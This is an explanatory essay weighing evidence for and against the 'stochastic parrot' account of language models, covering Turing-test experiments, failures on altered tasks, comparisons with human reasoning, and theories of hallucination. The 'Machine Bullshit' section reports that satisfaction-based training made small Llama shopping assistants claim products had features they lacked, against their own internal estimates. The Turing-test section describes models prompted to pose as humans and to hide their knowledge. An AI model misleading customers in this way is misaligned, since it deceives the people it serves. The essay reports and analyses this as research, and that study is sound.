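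The advice about the bear is harder to interpret, because GPT-3 may only have reproduced it from published safety guidance. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael also objects that GPT-3 is not much of a helpful companion if Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully. But Bender and Koller had also varied their prompts. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They report that Robinson and the survivalist gave the best results of the characters they tried.

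Changing a prompt can't give a model information it never learned, unless the answer is in the prompt. So a success after several attempts is evidence that the information was there, while one failure, like BERT's with the robin, is weak evidence that it wasn't. GPT-2's "seven" was spoken by a character in what turned into a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*, so the mistake may reflect the character rather than the model's ability to add. Successes can also mislead, because a person who reads twenty outputs and keeps the best one has contributed some of the sense in it, which fits the audience claim.

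### A sufficiently sensitive test

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, because it can't connect what it says to the world. They had in mind the kind of test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which one is the person.

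Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several experiments of this kind. The first two used a simpler version in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of 855 games with its most successful prompt, compared with 66% for real people. They repeated the experiment with 500 new participants and five-minute conversations in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). GPT-4 passed for human in 54% of its games, real people in 67% and ELIZA in 22%.

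Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's version of the test, with two simultaneous conversations. They told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When the models had these instructions, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without them, the figures fell to 36% and 38%.

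These results don't refute Bender and Koller's prediction, because the systems weren't pure language models. Jones and Bergen describe large language models as learning from feedback as well as from the statistics of text. The nearest thing to a test of a pure model is an experiment by GPT-3's developers, which Michael discusses. People asked to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But they couldn't put questions to the model, and Bender replied that human abilities "extend far beyond generating journalistic prose".

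The topics of conversation matter too. The judges in 2025 made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Bender and Koller had conceded that the octopus could manage small talk, so even a pure language model that passed would mostly have done what they expected it could do. Harder questions did help in the 2024 experiment, where judges who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time. That doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 was too ignorant to pass, because it had been instructed not to show too much knowledge, especially of mathematics and languages. In the 2025 experiment, some of the most accurate verdicts came when a judge recognized the human by something the person didn't know, whereas Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed by what it lacked.

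Jones and Bergen list Bender and Koller among those who think no behavioral test can measure intelligence. That description fits Bender and Koller's view of whether the Turing test measures intelligence, but not their prediction, which is about behavior. The word "sufficiently" makes the prediction hard to refute, since anyone can call a test insensitive once a machine has passed it.

Sometimes that response is correct. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences that seem to require common sense. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that she answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Later work supported her. Researchers found accidental cues in the sentences, and models scored above 90% while still doing badly on other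 tests of understanding. But as Michael says, no evidence could change the mind of someone who always answered this way. To make the prediction falsifiable, Bender and Koller would have to name a test and a passing score before a pure language model takes it.

The experiments provide some evidence about the audience claim. If readers supplied all the coherence of a machine's text, they should do the same for ELIZA, yet ELIZA won only 23% of its games in 2025, while GPT-4.5 won 73%. The judges came from the same pool, so the difference must lie largely in the text. But GPT-4o, which had no persona, won just 21%, and ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment. Nobody thinks ELIZA understands more than these models do. Judges mostly cited style and the flow of conversation, and a chatbot's usual polite, tidy manner makes it easy to spot. Lupyan, arguing against Bender and Hanna, treats the Turing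 test result as evidence that language models have learned to use language proficiently. It is some evidence of that, but a test on which ELIZA and GPT-4o score about the same is poor evidence for or against understanding.

### What the training objective leaves open

The most common argument for the strong hypothesis is based on how models are trained rather than how they behave. Its proponents reason that because developers train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens from their statistics is all it does. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, think this rests on a misunderstanding of optimization. They borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full explanation of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. Engineers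 specify a language model's training objective and know its hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications, but this isn't enough to know what procedures the billions of learned parameters implement.

Arithmetic shows why. Suppose a network's training text consists of 80 of the 100 possible sums of two one-digit numbers. The network could store 80 separate answers, or it could develop a method of adding. Either way it can predict the training text almost perfectly, and the penalty $-\ln P$ falls close to zero, so the penalty on those sums can't reveal which it has done. The other 20 sums can. A network that has only stored answers might spread its probability evenly over the 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18. Its average penalty on the new sums is then

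$$-\ln \frac{1}{19} \approx 2.94$$

whereas the penalty for a network that adds stays near zero.

Much of the text in pretraining is new to the model, so a general method will often lower the penalty where stored answers don't. This is a reason to expect that training sometimes produces general methods, but it doesn't guarantee them, because training changes the parameters in small steps and may stop at a rule of thumb that works for the common cases. The objective is compatible with a parrot and with something much more capable. Likewise, in the moon example, "Neil Armstrong" may well be the most probable continuation, but a model could arrive at that probability from a memorized string, or from a stored fact that it can also use to answer questions worded in unfamiliar ways.

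The word "stochastic" doesn't settle the matter either. Floridi and colleagues call the internal processes of models "entirely stochastic", but a transformer computes its probabilities by fixed arithmetic, and chance normally enters only when a program picks a token. In their own discussion of randomness, a man named Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, and his clothes look random to people who don't know about the coin. A chess program that chooses at random among its three best moves is stochastic, but it still has to calculate which moves are best.

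### From the hypothesis to predictions

Evidence about the mechanism therefore has to come from behavior on well-chosen cases and from inside the model. The strong hypothesis has fairly definite consequences if surface patterns are limited to what a program could tabulate. In an old puzzle, for example, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. Text about this puzzle usually describes seven crossings. If a new version says that the boat holds everything at once, one crossing is enough, but the surface patterns still favor seven. The table applies the same reasoning to six kinds of evidence.

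| Evidence | What the strong hypothesis leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Text consists of passages from the training data, or close variants with similar words exchanged | Long, correct text that has no near match in the training data |
| Word frequency | A model does better when the wording of the question and answer is common, even if the task is equally hard | Equal accuracy on common and rare wordings |
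| Small task changes | A model gives the answer to the familiar version | The answer changes when the change matters and stays the same when it doesn't |
| Truth | A model repeats a falsehood that is more common in text than the truth | A model reliably gives the truth where the falsehood is more common |
| Internal states | Internal activity reflects words and their usual neighbors, and nothing about the situation they describe | A probe finds the state of that situation, and an intervention on it changes the output as expected |
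| New problems | A model succeeds only where the training data contain a similar solved problem | Correct solutions to problems that nobody had solved, by methods that aren't close variants of known ones |

Post-training complicates several rows. If raters reward true answers, a chatbot may avoid a popular falsehood because the feedback changed which patterns it favors. A result from a chatbot is therefore evidence about the hypothesis only as applied to chatbots. To extend it to pure language models, researchers have to repeat the experiment on a model that has only been pretrained, which is why Zimmerman and colleagues included one.

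A correct prediction also doesn't favor an account if its rivals predict the same thing. Suppose a rival account holds that training gives models general but imperfect methods, which work best on familiar material. It also predicts that models do worse with rare wordings, so finding this effect gives no reason to prefer the parrot account. One way to measure an account's explanatory reach is to count the established facts that it predicts and its rivals don't. If the strong hypothesis correctly predicted five facts and the rival correctly predicted four of those and three more, the hypothesis would have a reach of one and the rival a reach of three. This count is crude, since some facts are much more surprising than others, and it depends on which rivals one considers.

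On Bender's reading, "stochastic parrot" doesn't explain anything, and she doesn't claim that it does. Rival accounts must also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Models probably do rely sometimes on surface patterns and sometimes on something deeper, but this view fits every possible result unless its supporters say in advance on which tasks models will do each.

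## Does it explain why models fail when a task is slightly changed?

If a model relies on surface patterns, it should keep giving the familiar answer after someone changes the question. Researchers have found many such failures, which are the best-known evidence for the stochastic parrot account. These failures bear on the process claim and the strong parrot hypothesis. They have less to do with meaning or intent, since someone who can't add in base 9 may still know what "nine" means.

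### Cues in the questions

Bender and Koller cited two experiments from 2019 as signs that BERT understood less than its scores suggested. The first, in Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a test in which a model has to complete an argument. One question gives the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The model chooses between two assumptions: that other search engines don't redirect to Google, or that all of them do. Only the first supports the claim. BERT's best score was 77%, just three points below the average for people without training.

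Niven and Kao found that the right assumption was more likely than the wrong one to contain the word "not". In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and choosing that one was correct 61% of the time. There were other cues like this. When the researchers hid the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to complete, BERT still scored 71%. They then added a second copy of each question with the claim reversed, which made the other assumption correct. For example, the reversed claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. A cue that gave the right answer in one copy therefore gave the wrong answer in the other, and BERT's best score dropped to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

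The other experiment concerned entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers generated thousands of pairs on which this and similar shortcuts fail. Four systems, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on them, although guessing would again get 50%. Scores so far below chance mean that the systems were consistently following a wrong rule.

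The strong hypothesis predicts both results. However, both concern BERT after further training on a specific task, and that training rewarded the shortcuts. Niven and Kao's test had only 1,210 training examples. In the collection that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used, 2,158 examples agreed with the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it. When they added 30,000 examples like those in their test to the training data, BERT did very well on the test, and part of the improvement carried over to types of sentence they had left out. So BERT could learn something better than the shortcut, and limited training data explains its failure at least as well as the parrot account does.

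More data doesn't always help, though. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), researchers trained BERT on a confined kind of logic, using examples from the whole range of possible problems. BERT became almost perfect on problems sampled the same way as the training examples but failed on problems sampled slightly differently. The researchers concluded that it had learned statistical features of the problems instead of the rules, and that removing all such features from the training data is computationally infeasible.

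### A cipher worked by hand

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made predictions about much larger models. They reasoned that because developers train a model to predict internet text, it should do best when the task and the answer are both common in such text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. If A is 0 and Z is 25, the rule for decoding a letter c with a shift of n is

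$$p = (c - n) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means adding 26 if the result is negative. Take the word "bjy" with a shift of 13. B is 1, and 1 − 13 = −12, which becomes 14, or O. J is 9, which gives −4 and then 22, or W. Y is 24, which gives 11, or L. The word is "owl". With a shift of 2, "owl" becomes "qyn", and decoding it is if anything easier, because 16 − 2, 24 − 2 and 13 − 2 give the same three letters without any wrapping around.

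GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers depended heavily on the shift. It decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. The three it could handle are the most common online. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining how the cipher works.

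GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. When decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it got 51% of ordinary sentences right but only 13% of sentences with improbable words in scrambled order. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own" instead of "owl".

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Given an encoded text x, the best guess is the answer y that maximizes

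$$P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The first factor is how well y fits the code, and the second is how common y is. Common wording outweighs the code only when the decoding is unreliable. In this cipher, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so they differ by one letter. Suppose a model's decoding of "bjy" favors "owl" by 9 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as common after "a bridge of their". The odds in favor of "own" are then 1,000 × 1/9, or about 111 to 1. If the decoding favored "owl" by 9,999 to 1, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favor of "owl".

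The effect of common answers is weak evidence for the parrot account in particular, because any system that decodes unreliably and fills the gaps with likely answers will show this effect, as people do when they read bad handwriting. The contrast between shifts is more revealing. A general method of shifting letters that works for shifts of 1 and 3 should also work for 2, so GPT-4 had probably learned each popular cipher separately.

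Even so, word co-occurrence can't explain how GPT-4 got 13% of the scrambled sentences exactly right. One was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", which no table of likely word sequences would produce, so GPT-4 must have used the letters. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 got nothing right for most shifts when asked for the answer directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt showed how to work letter by letter. McCoy and colleagues say their claims are about which tasks are harder for models, not about what models can't do.

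A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It still decoded 92% of common sentences correctly but only 47% of improbable ones. But much of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time and from the second letters only 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The model also wrote longer reasoning for some of the rare tasks, even when it got them right.

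### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed an assumption in tasks that models did well. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the total is 82. The procedure is the same except for when to carry. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right when told to think step by step.

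| Task | Change | Familiar version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a Python program's result | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% |
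| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

The researchers checked that the model had understood the instructions. When asked for the next number in base 9, for example, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. The chess result is the most damaging, because guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The strong hypothesis predicts these declines but doesn't easily explain the successes. Each addition problem had different answers in the two bases, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would have scored zero. When asked for the answer directly in base 9, an early version of Claude scored 0.2%, which fits that description, but GPT-4 scored 23.4%. One worked sum raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen sums can't supply the answers to a thousand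 others, so the model must have had a more general method that the examples helped it apply.

Familiarity still mattered, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together. They also admit some changes may make a task harder for anyone. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first have to recall it in the usual key and then transpose it.

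Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in GSM-Symbolic (2024). They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o lost less than a percentage point. The researchers also stressed that some models' scores varied by 12 to 15 points between the best and worst of the 50 sets. Chance alone could do that. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of

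$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. (The spread is smaller if some problems are reliably easier than others.)

A second change in the same study, adding an irrelevant remark to the problem, had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview. This fits the parrot account well, because word problems in textbooks seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need. It also fits Grice's view that a cooperative speaker has a reason for mentioning something. A reader who assumes that the small kiwis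 matter has misjudged the examiner's purpose, but may still know how to add.

A model may sometimes fail a changed task because it lacks one particular piece of knowledge. GPT-3.5 failed the story about Sam and the popcorn when the bag was transparent. Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2025 study that traced many such errors to gaps in what models know about the physical world. When the researchers stated explicitly that a person looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it, many of the errors disappeared.

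### Facts in one direction, definitions without use

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse" in 2023. When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, it succeeded 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, and it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. The researchers also trained models on invented facts that always put the name before the description. Given the description, the models almost never produced the right name, and they assigned it no higher probability than a random name.

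The reversal curse fits the process claim better than any other failure in this section. An n-gram table has the same defect, because the count for "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary" doesn't help it continue "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". But the defect is in what the models retained from training, since they could usually answer in one direction when the prompt contained the fact in the other. Later researchers greatly reduced the curse by also training on reversed text, which again suggests that the order of the training data caused it. One-directional recall doesn't by itself show that a model's words are unconnected to the world, because a printed phone book has the same limitation and its entries are still connected to real people.

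In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a different gap, between explaining a concept and applying it. GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a definition was correct, the models' "potemkin rate", a measure of failure to apply the concept, was 55% for recognizing examples and 40% for producing or editing them.

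The 55% is double the models' actual error rate of about 28%. Guessing gets half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 100% stand for pure guessing. Being right about 72% of the time is poor for someone who can state the definition, but it is well above chance on examples that the definition doesn't list. The parrot account predicts the direction of the gap, because definitions are more common in text than applications of them to new cases, but it doesn't predict that the models would be right so often. Mancoridis and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that exams work for people because someone who can answer the key questions about a concept can usually use it. The same exam shows less about models if they make different mistakes from people.

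### Puzzles that get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models made the early moves correctly but did much worse beyond about 8 disks, where they broke rules and repeated positions. They also wrote less when a puzzle was too hard for them. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Critics suggested this was because the models already knew it, so the researchers tried a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and got the same result.

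*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blames the limit on how much a model can write. At its estimate of 10 tokens per move, an answer for 8 disks needs 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. That is well within the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. But if a model writes out the whole list again at every step, it needs roughly

$$5 \times 255^2 \approx 325{,}000$$

tokens, which is far too many. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this explanation by running the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so the models were evidently not rewriting the list at every step, and the researchers concluded that length limits were not the main problem.

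Occasional errors over many moves are a more plausible explanation. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time will complete all 127 moves for 7 disks in 28% of attempts, all 255 moves for 8 disks in 8%, and all 1,023 moves for 10 disks almost never. The "collapse" could therefore happen to anyone who knows the method but occasionally slips, so it isn't specific to stochastic parrots. Such slips would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

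This explanation doesn't work for River Crossing, a puzzle related to the one about the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Several actor-agent pairs have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. Some of the largest versions in the original test had no solution, so failing them is not evidence of a weakness in the models. The researchers answered that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, though the same models could make far more correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online. This contrast between a famous puzzle and a less familiar one is the best evidence for the parrot account in the dispute. However, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that models solved solvable versions with more than 100 pairs. A boat with room for four lets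 any number of pairs cross by repeating one pattern, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

Keller and Eisenmann object to concluding from these failures that the models don't think. That conclusion follows only if thinking is all or nothing, and they argue that abilities come in degrees, in people as well.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2025, and their scores don't show what current models can do. Scores on second-letter acronyms rose from 3% to 99.9% in about a year. By July 2025, as Keller and Eisenmann note, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. A model with a code interpreter can also write a few lines of Python that decode every shift equally well or list every move for 15 disks. McCoy and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2024. The program then does the part that used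 to go wrong, but the model still has to understand the task well enough to write the program.

A preference for familiar answers could persist even in models that seldom make these mistakes. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (November 2026) uses shift ciphers to measure such preferences directly. The researchers gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must have come from the model. They tested small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

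### How people do on the same kinds of task

People also reason better about familiar things. The best-known example is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A has a 3 on the back, and the task is to turn over only the cards that could break it. The answer is the A and any number other than 3, but most people choose the A and the 3. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version in which the cards represented drinkers and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Of these students, 73% solved it, and none solved the version with letters and numbers. The two versions have the same logical form, but the gap is larger than any in the table of GPT-4's results.

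Belief also interferes with logical reasoning. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but that conclusion is true. In experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted invalid arguments like this 71% of the time, but accepted invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions only 10% of the time. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show the same bias. Wu and colleagues also found it in all the models they tested, which did better when the premises were true.

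People make mistakes similar to several of the other failures. When French researchers asked 97 primary school children how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, 76 calculated an age from the numbers. Readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, much as GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own". In 1942 Abraham Luchins had people measure out water with three jars. Several problems had the same solution: fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After solving these, many people kept trying that method on a problem where it failed and a simple subtraction would have worked.

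People make such mistakes too, so the mistakes alone don't prove that a system only repeats patterns. A defender of the parrot account can reply that people's mistakes are less extreme, and some evidence supports this. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen gave part of their entailment test to 95 online workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). BERT was nearly perfect when the second sentence followed and mostly wrong when it didn't, so the workers' mistakes probably didn't come from the same shortcut.

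For the later tests, the comparison with people is mostly guesswork. McCoy and colleagues expect that people who can decode a shift of 3 could also decode a shift of 2, and Wu and colleagues expect that people could add in base 9 given enough time. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither group tested people on the same problems. GPT-4 also often had to answer at once, while a person decoding "qyn" would count through the alphabet on paper, which makes the two harder to compare.

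## Does it explain why models state falsehoods fluently?

Models also give wrong answers to questions that require no working out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call a fluent falsehood like this a hallucination.

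Under the stochastic parrot account, a model combines words according to how often they go together, so nothing in the process distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The model gets Einstein's birthday right because many pages give the same date. When the person is obscure, the model still follows "was born on" with a date, because a date usually comes next, but that date can be right only by luck. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made a similar argument in 2022, writing that language models make things up because nobody designed them to express an underlying body of information.

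This explanation combines the process claim with the world-model claim, and its predictions are mostly correct. Falsehoods are as fluent as truths, rare for famous facts and common for obscure ones. Models also pick up popular misconceptions from their training text, although post-training reduces this. But even a system with an excellent model of the world would not know most people's birthdays, so the question is why a model that lacks the information answers anyway.

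### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater turned the explanation into a philosophical thesis in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They think ChatGPT produces its true and false statements in the same way, so it is bullshitting even when it is right. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a fault in a system that normally perceives the world.

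"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead people about their aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say anything true, and any intentions it does have reflect what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce text that sounds like a person's.

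The first half of this argument proves little. A thermometer has no intentions, but its readings still depend on the temperature. The second half depends on what developers train a model to do. In *Output first*, a talk about the debate, Wyatt sets out David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's objection that models tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth. They also object that a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, whereas it is doubtful that a chatbot could. Their last objection is that the thesis condemns too much. Wyatt illustrates this with two cases that both count as bullshit by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition. In one, ChatGPT lists five nonexistent articles on theories of truth. In the other, Claude acts as a referee for a philosophy journal and finds real flaws in a draft.

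Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead. An assertion that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this test, the list of articles is bullshit and the referee's report isn't, but a careful doctor's honest misdiagnosis is bullshit too. The test also can't explain why a model produces falsehoods, because it leaves out how the model produced them. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also rejects the thesis because its implications are implausible, and draws on philosophical theories of what gives an artifact its function.

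*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends a version that doesn't require mental states: a system is bullshitting if its reward function doesn't depend on whether its output is true. This is an improvement, because anyone who knows how developers reward a model can check whether it meets that condition. It also means that the thesis holds for chatbots rewarded for pleasing the user, but not for those rewarded for solutions that a program has verified.

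Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference. They compare what a model claims with its internal estimate of the truth, which they take from the probabilities it assigns to the answers when they put the question to it as multiple choice. If p is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and y is 1 when the model claims that it is true and 0 when it claims that it is false, their "Bullshit Index" is

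$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a shopping assistant's estimates that four phones are waterproof are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it says that the first two are waterproof and the others aren't, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says so of the first and third, r drops to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A liar who always said the opposite of what he believed would also score near 0, since his claims would depend on his beliefs.

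In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had small Llama models act as shopping assistants. The prompt indicated that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, indicated that it didn't, or left the question open. Before training on human feedback, Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it didn't and 20.9% of cases where the prompt left the question open. After training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, those figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. The researchers report that the models' internal estimates changed much less than their claims.

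This supports the version in *The Polite Liar*, at least for small models that developers train to please. It is a problem for the original argument, in which indifference to the truth comes from predicting text, because the models followed the facts better before the extra training than after it. The index also assumes that a model has its own estimate of the truth to disregard, which the parrot account tends to deny.

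### Why error-free text still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that doesn't mention indifference. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods and show that a model fitted to it will usually produce some anyway. They argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, so whatever makes recognition difficult also causes errors in what a model writes.

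Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the recognition task, half of the statements come from real text and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a judge in this task. If $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model would produce the statement x, the judge accepts x when

$$\hat{p}(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

and otherwise rejects it. The judge can make two kinds of mistake:

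1. It accepts an error. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model produces them more than a tenth of the time.
2. It rejects a valid statement. Suppose that the rejected valid statements make up a tenth of real text. A model that matches the text in this respect also devotes a tenth of its output to statements that the judge rejects. There are few valid statements compared with errors, and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that tenth must be errors.

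Each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, so the model's error rate is about double the judge's:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little total probability could lower its penalty by adjusting that total.

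If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best a model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. The probability is just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements and none of the errors, and its misclassification rate is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

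To find how often a model will meet such people, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be something new. Imagine a training text with 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday it mentions only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one in five further questions about birthdays will concern someone whose birthday the text never gives. (The model might remember all of the birthdays it has seen once. They matter because they indicate how many it hasn't seen.) For N training statements and a singleton rate sr, the theorem for birthdays is

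$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With the numbers above, the second term is 0.005 and the third 0.015, so a calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. A matching theorem shows that a suitable method can keep errors to about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The third term is large for small collections, however. With a million statements it is 0.118, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

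A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would assign probability 1 to an answer people seldom write, so δ would be large and the bound would no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that match the distribution of text. They point out that a database of questions and answers, with a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

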